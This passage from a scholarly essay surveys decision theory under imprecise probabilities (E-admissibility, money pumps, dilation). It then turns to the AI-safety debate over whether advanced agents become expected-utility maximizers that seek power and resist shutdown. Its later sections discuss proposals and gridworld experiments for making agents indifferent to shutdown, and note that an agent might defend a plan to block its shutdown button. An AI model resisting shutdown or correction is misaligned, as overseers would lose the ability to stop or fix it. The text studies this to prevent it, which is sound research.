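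The best defence of rejecting C is that she can do better by tossing a coin to choose between A and B. C guarantees 0.4, and a cautious person might well want that when neither bet guarantees an expected utility above 0.25. But the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 at every probability, so even maximality rejects C when the toss is an option. The two rules therefore disagree about this menu only if she cannot toss a coin or cannot trust herself to abide by the result.

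In a 2010 paper on coherent choice functions, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane based their theory on these choices from whole menus. A choice function takes a menu and returns the options the agent has not ruled out. It is coherent if some fixed set of probabilities and utilities generates it by E-admissibility. They showed that any two different sets of probabilities, whatever their shape, generate different choice functions.

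An agent whose probabilities for E fill the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75 has the same preferences between any two bets on E as an agent who has only the two endpoints, because a bet that is better at both endpoints is better everywhere between them. But the two agents can choose differently when offered A, B and a sure 0.6. The first may take the 0.6, which beats both bets when E has probability 0.5. The second must choose A or B, because at each endpoint one of the bets is worth 0.75.

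This matters because Levi required the set of probabilities to be convex, and Seidenfeld came to doubt that requirement. His argument uses a second event, F, that the agent considers irrelevant to E. In De Bock and de Cooman's example, E concerns the condition of a patient in a Brussels hospital and F concerns the weather at the South Pole. It would be silly to pay anything to let the weather decide which treatment the patient gets.

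Suppose one expert gives E and F a probability of 0.25 each, another gives them 0.75 each, and both consider the events independent. Consider an option that yields A if F happens and B if it doesn't. Both experts value it at 0.625, but each values either A or B at 0.75, so an agent who uses only their two opinions will not choose it. The average of their opinions gives E and F a probability of 0.5 each but a probability of 0.3125 of happening together, where independence would require 0.25. The same arithmetic caused the problem for Anna and Ben. Under the average opinion, A and B are worth 0.5 each and the option is still worth 0.625, so an agent with a convex set of opinions, which includes the average, may pay up to 0.125 to have F determine whether they get A or B.

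De Bock and de Cooman generalize the example into a requirement that the agent always refuse to pay for irrelevant information. They find that this requirement has very strong consequences and could support an argument for E-admissibility. It also counts against Levi's convexity condition, so Seidenfeld, who was Levi's student, kept Levi's rule of E-admissibility but dropped convexity.

### Refusing free information

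An agent should welcome information that *is* relevant if it is free. I. J. Good proved that if she has a single probability function, looking at free information before choosing can't lower her expected utility, because she can still choose what she would have chosen without it.

In 2002 Seidenfeld used an example with a fair coin to compare Γ-maximin with E-admissibility on this point. The agent can pay 0.40 now for a bet that turns into A if the coin lands heads and into B if it lands tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 at every probability of E, so she expects to gain 0.10. Or she can see the coin first, and then either pay 0.35 for her choice of A or B or take a sure 0.05.

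Once she has seen the coin, a Γ-maximin agent takes the 0.05, because either bet could be worth as little as 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10. She foresees this, so she buys the mixed bet now for a gain of 0.10 without looking at the coin, even though looking is free and would let her bet at a lower price.

Her trouble comes from what Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, call dilation. Before the toss, the mixed bet has a probability of exactly 0.5 of winning. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, that probability widens to a range from 0.25 to 0.75. So she knows in advance that seeing the result will make her less certain.

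Seidenfeld held that an agent who follows E-admissibility accepts the information. After the toss, her options are A, B and C, each reduced by 0.35, so she rejects the sure 0.05 and buys a bet. For each probability of E, the better bet has an expected gain of at least 0.15, which is more than 0.10.

But the rule doesn't make her stick to one probability. The following check is not in Seidenfeld's paper. She may choose A whether the coin lands heads or tails. If she expects to do so, waiting to see the coin amounts to buying A for 0.35, which is worth −0.10 when the probability of E is 0.25. Buying the mixed bet now is worth 0.10 at every probability. She therefore does better not to look when the probability is 0.25, so E-admissibility lets her refuse. It also lets her look, because waiting is worth 0.40 when the probability is 0.75. She must wait only if she expects to match her bet to the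 coin, taking A on heads and B on tails or the reverse, because waiting is then worth 0.15 at every probability.

Seidenfeld's contrast therefore holds in a weaker form. In this example, Γ-maximin requires the agent to refuse free information, while E-admissibility only permits it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which Seidenfeld wrote with Schervish and Kadane, showed that an agent with imprecise probabilities may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence.

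How bad that is depends on whether permitting a foolish choice counts against a theory as much as requiring one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, think it does not, and prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence to theories that require her to. By that standard E-admissibility does better here than Γ-maximin. But it still leaves the agent to avoid the bad combinations herself, because once she has looked, E-admissibility does not require the bet she buys to fit with the one she would have bought had the coin landed the other way.

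## 2010 to 2026: money pumps against incompleteness and the argument about AI agents

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up paying for something she already had. Suppose she holds bet A and can swap it for bet B, and can then swap B for A minus 0.1. Levi's rule permits the first swap because she may choose either bet. It also permits the second because A minus 0.1 is still better than B whenever the probability of E is above 0.55. After both swaps she has A minus 0.1, although she could have kept A.

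At the start, E-admissibility rules out every plan that ends this way, because A is better than A minus 0.1 at every probability in her set. She loses only if she applies the rule afresh after the first swap, when A is no longer an option and so the rule no longer excludes A minus 0.1.

She may lose, but the rule also lets her keep B. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump "forcing" only if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. This one is not forcing, and he admits that it would be a poor way to make money, because the exploiter might end up having only traded B for A.

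Huntley and Troffaes studied the property that Levi's rule lacks here, which they call subtree perfectness. It requires that the plans that are best at the start also be the only best ones at every later choice point they reach. Very few rules meet this requirement, because it in effect demands a complete ranking. When some options are removed and at least one acceptable option remains, the rule must accept exactly the acceptable options that are left. Levi's rule accepts A and B from the three possible results, so once A is gone it should accept only B, but it also accepts A minus 0.1.

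They also found that backward induction can work without subtree perfectness. In related work they showed that it works for E-admissibility, though not for Γ-maximin, if the agent compares whole plans again at each earlier step. In the money pump, she keeps both B and A minus 0.1 as candidates at the second step, then drops A minus 0.1 when she compares it with A at the first. She still has to remember that she dropped A minus 0.1 once she holds B.

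### From "may lose" to "must lose"

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational agents must have precise probabilities, because imprecise ones permit an agent to pass up a sure gain, even if they don't require it. In his example, one bet loses $10 if E happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet, offered straight afterwards, reverses these payoffs, so taking both yields $5 whatever happens. If the agent's probabilities for E range from 0.25 to 0.75, each bet's expected value ranges from −$3.75 to $8.75, so an agent who considers the bets one at a time may decline both.

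Elga thought that no rational agent who knew both bets were coming would decline both. He also thought that she could not cite her refusal of the first bet as a reason to take the second, because someone who was never offered the first would face the same choice with the same prospects.

Gustafsson went further and built a pump that he argues is forcing. His version is abstract, but bets A and B can illustrate it. The agent holds A and knows that she will get four offers in turn, each of which ends the series if she accepts:

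1. A minus 0.1
2. A minus 0.2
3. B
4. B minus 0.1

If she declines all four, she keeps A. Gustafsson's argument requires her to be cautious. She must not go on if she might end up with something worse than what she can have now and could not end up with anything she prefers to it.

At the fourth offer she might choose either A or B minus 0.1, since she has no preference between them. So she must take B at the third offer, because going on might leave her with B minus 0.1, which is worse than B, or with A, which she doesn't prefer to B. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between A minus 0.2 and B, and again might choose either. At the first offer, going on might leave her with A minus 0.2, which is worse than A minus 0.1, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A minus 0.1. So she accepts A minus 0.1, though she could have had A for free.

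Gustafsson defends this caution by returning to the two swaps, from A to B and from B to A minus 0.1. Making both is irrational, so at least one of the choices must be too. He argues that the second can't be, because A is no longer available and only the remaining options should matter, so the first must be irrational. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps B.

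This is hard to believe of someone who is sure that she will keep B. Gustafsson concedes that the argument fails if rationality can require her to follow a plan she doesn't prefer to abandon. He replies that the plan has lost its point at the fourth offer, because her only reason for planning to refuse B minus 0.1 was that she could have had B, and now she can't. The case for completeness therefore depends on separability, the principle that resolute agents reject.

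Completeness in turn supports much of the rest of his case for expected utility theory. Without it, he can still argue that a preference must not reverse when the agent mixes both options with a third. But his argument that the preference must survive the mixing assumes completeness. Seidenfeld and colleagues' 1995 axioms include that stronger form of independence, so someone who keeps that axiom but gives up completeness can't use his argument to defend it.

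*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) presents proofs that, given a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Under Negative Dominance, an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Levi's agent violates this principle if bets A and B count as prizes, because she prefers a coin toss between them to a sure 0.4 but doesn't prefer either bet to the 0.4.

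Her preference for the toss makes sense here because the toss protects her against being wrong about E. That preference is harder to defend if the gap in her preferences comes from her values. If someone can't compare apples with oranges, a coin toss still gives them one or the other, and doesn't make either better.

### The coherence argument about AI

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how capable machines will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will be expected utility maximizers, because they will avoid such strategies. Many of these writers add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

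In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley collected examples of this argument. One writer says that if you avoid certain destructive behaviours, "you will be behaving as if you have a utility function". Thornley replied that no theorem proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility and aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

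That leaves money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions. Gustafsson's are about rationality, and he holds that one possible money pump is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, however unlikely anyone is to face it. A prediction about machines also needs some reason to think that training, or the machine's own reasoning, will remove the gaps in its preferences.

Thornley also proposed a rule that would let an agent keep its incomplete preferences, which is that it never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A, so it must refuse A minus 0.1 and keep B. In Gustafsson's longer pump, an agent that declines the first offer can't accept the second, and one that declines the third can't accept the fourth, so the agent ends up with A or B.

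If the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the rule never makes it act against a strict preference. Suppose the rule required it to refuse Y, because it had turned down something better, and take Z, although it preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than the option it had turned down. Everything ahead would then have been worse than that option, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned it down.

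But the rule makes choice depend on history. Suppose two agents each hold B and can trade it for A minus 0.1. The one that gave up A to get B must refuse, while the one that had B all along may accept, although their preferences and options are now the same. This violates Hammond's conditions. The rule is still less demanding than resolute choice, because Thornley's agent uses its past only to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

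If Seidenfeld's side accepts this defence, it loses his disputed proof against agents who violate independence. Rabinowicz had defended such agents by supposing that they stick to a plan as long as they gain nothing by departing from it. Thornley's rule breaks ties in much the same way, so if agents with incomplete preferences may follow it, agents who violate independence may stick to their plans too. The better case against them is then Gustafsson's 2020 argument, which doesn't depend on ties.

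### Subagents and contracts

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) objected in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are unstable even if nobody exploits them. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John ranks pepperoni pizza above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

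The two members could do better with a contract made in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, they will get one offer of anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, one offer of pepperoni. With vetoes, they are equally likely to finish with mushroom or anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, they are equally likely to finish with anchovy or pepperoni, and both members prefer this. When one offer is more common than the other, they can randomize how often each member gives way, so that the chance of anchovy stays the same and the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni.

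Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The sweetening test detects these gaps, and once the agent has removed them all, a utility function describes its choices. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier. He wrote out the new argument prompted by Thornley's plan to use incomplete preferences for AI safety.

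Thornley answered that the contract repairs a bad decision rule, under which the committee accepts a trade only if it prefers the offer to what it has now, without considering later offers. He proposed instead the "Caprice Rule", which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. An agent that follows this rule and sees the route from mushroom to pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, so it needs no contract. The rule also covers a case that his first rule seems to leave open, in which the agent takes A minus 0.1 at Gustafsson's first offer because it expects to end up with B otherwise.

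If the agent doesn't look ahead, it never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who looks ahead on its behalf might complete its preferences, but Thornley pointed out that this doesn't always help. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B has a 0.5 chance of missing an improved A if it chooses A, and a 0.5 chance of missing an improved B if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p.

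Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose an agent can swap A for B and, if it swaps, has an even chance of being offered A plus 0.1, which it would accept. Swapping is worth 0.55 whatever the probability of E, and keeping A is worth more than 0.55 if the probability of E is above 0.55. So E-admissibility lets the agent keep A.

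Another participant thought the agent should still swap. If the offer comes, it gets something better than A, and if not, it gets something no worse by its own preferences. But that standard makes its preferences circular. The agent would prefer B to a coin toss between B minus 0.1 and A plus 0.1, and would prefer that toss to A. By the same reasoning, it would prefer A to a toss between A minus 0.1 and B plus 0.1, and would prefer that toss to B.

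Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the members agree on how likely each offer is. If the members disagree, there may be no contract that both want, though bets or insurance between them might help.

The 1989 theorem about two Bayesians suggests a further limit, though this is an inference that Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss. If the two members of a committee differ in both their probabilities and their values, the only expected utility maximizers that respect all their shared preferences are the members themselves. A contract that turned the committee into a single maximizer would therefore have to put one member in charge or override a preference they share. They could draw lots for who takes charge, but both might prefer a compromise that neither would choose alone.

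The theorem doesn't rule out profitable contracts, because it covers every gamble the members could compare, while a contract only has to do better than the vetoes on the offers they actually expect. The members may therefore have good reason to fill some gaps in the group's preferences, but it doesn't follow that they will fill all of them and become one expected utility maximizer.

### How far the gaps survive

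Petersen (2023) treated the debate more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent discards any acceptable plan that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds for an agent that picks the best plan at each step, as long as the probabilities of events don't depend on its plans. It holds without that restriction for an agent that reasons backward and considers each way it might later break a tie. The agent's preferences don't need to be transitive, provided that no cycle contains a strict preference.

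He then asked whether repeated choices would gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect he calls trammelling. He found that, in decision trees without chance events, this can't happen if the agent discovers new choices but no new options. If new options do appear, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice. But if the options fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, the agent's choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

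That last result doesn't cover the agents that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had in mind. Levi's agent can't compare A with B, but she prefers a sure 0.8 to either, so her options don't divide into separate classes. Petersen also assumes precise probabilities throughout, so the incomplete preferences in his theorems come from values alone.

Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule only moves the problem to the moment when the agent picks a plan. After that, he argued, the agent acts as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. If the plan involves keeping the shutdown button from being pressed, the agent will defend it. Petersen replied that picking B over an improved A once doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might pick the improved A next time. He agreed that his rule alone would not make an agent safe to shut down.

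Petersen's references include Rabinowicz's 1997 paper on Seidenfeld, but nothing by Seidenfeld, Schervish or Kadane. He represents incomplete preferences with a set of probability and desirability functions, much as they did, but takes his theorem from the philosopher Richard Bradley. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) cites Aumann's 1962 paper for incompleteness. The ideas in these texts closely resemble the Carnegie Mellon work, but came through other authors.

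### Agents that don't mind being shut down

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences might be indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, but then any small improvement to the late one would make it prefer the late one. Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of equal length. For example, it prefers a short run with three coins to a short run with two, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many coins each contains.

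For uncertain cases, he adds a principle under which the agent doesn't mind shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the button, so if blocking has any downside, it has a reason not to.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so the sweetening test is needed to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

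*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to behave this way in gridworlds, simple simulated mazes. The reward function discounts repeated choices of the same length, so an agent gets more reward by varying how long it runs. The agents were scored on usefulness and on neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length. They came close to the best possible score on both. At least in mazes, training can produce the gaps without making the agent much worse at its task.

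Thornley has conceded a serious difficulty about whether a more capable agent would keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist losing that preference, because it would then choose Y, which it now considers worse. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it doesn't now consider worse than Y. So even if a money pump doesn't force the agent to fill its gaps, its present preferences may give it no reason to protect them.

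*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which the machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences. The human sends a message that includes a shutdown instruction, and the machine can block or cause its own shutdown. One condition is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the machine's other actions should not depend on each other. The non-Archimedean utilities in the title resemble the lexicographic utilities of 1990, which can put one consideration ahead of any amount of another.

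It is harder to tell whether present language models have incomplete preferences, because the usual way of measuring their preferences can't detect incompleteness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and required them to answer "A" or "B". They presented the outcomes in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of the preferences tested formed cycles.

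Those results provide much less evidence about completeness than about transitivity, because a model that doesn't rank two outcomes must still choose one, and the fitted utilities treat an even split between the choices as indifference. To distinguish indifference from incomparability, an experimenter would have to use the sweetening test, which means improving one outcome slightly and asking again.
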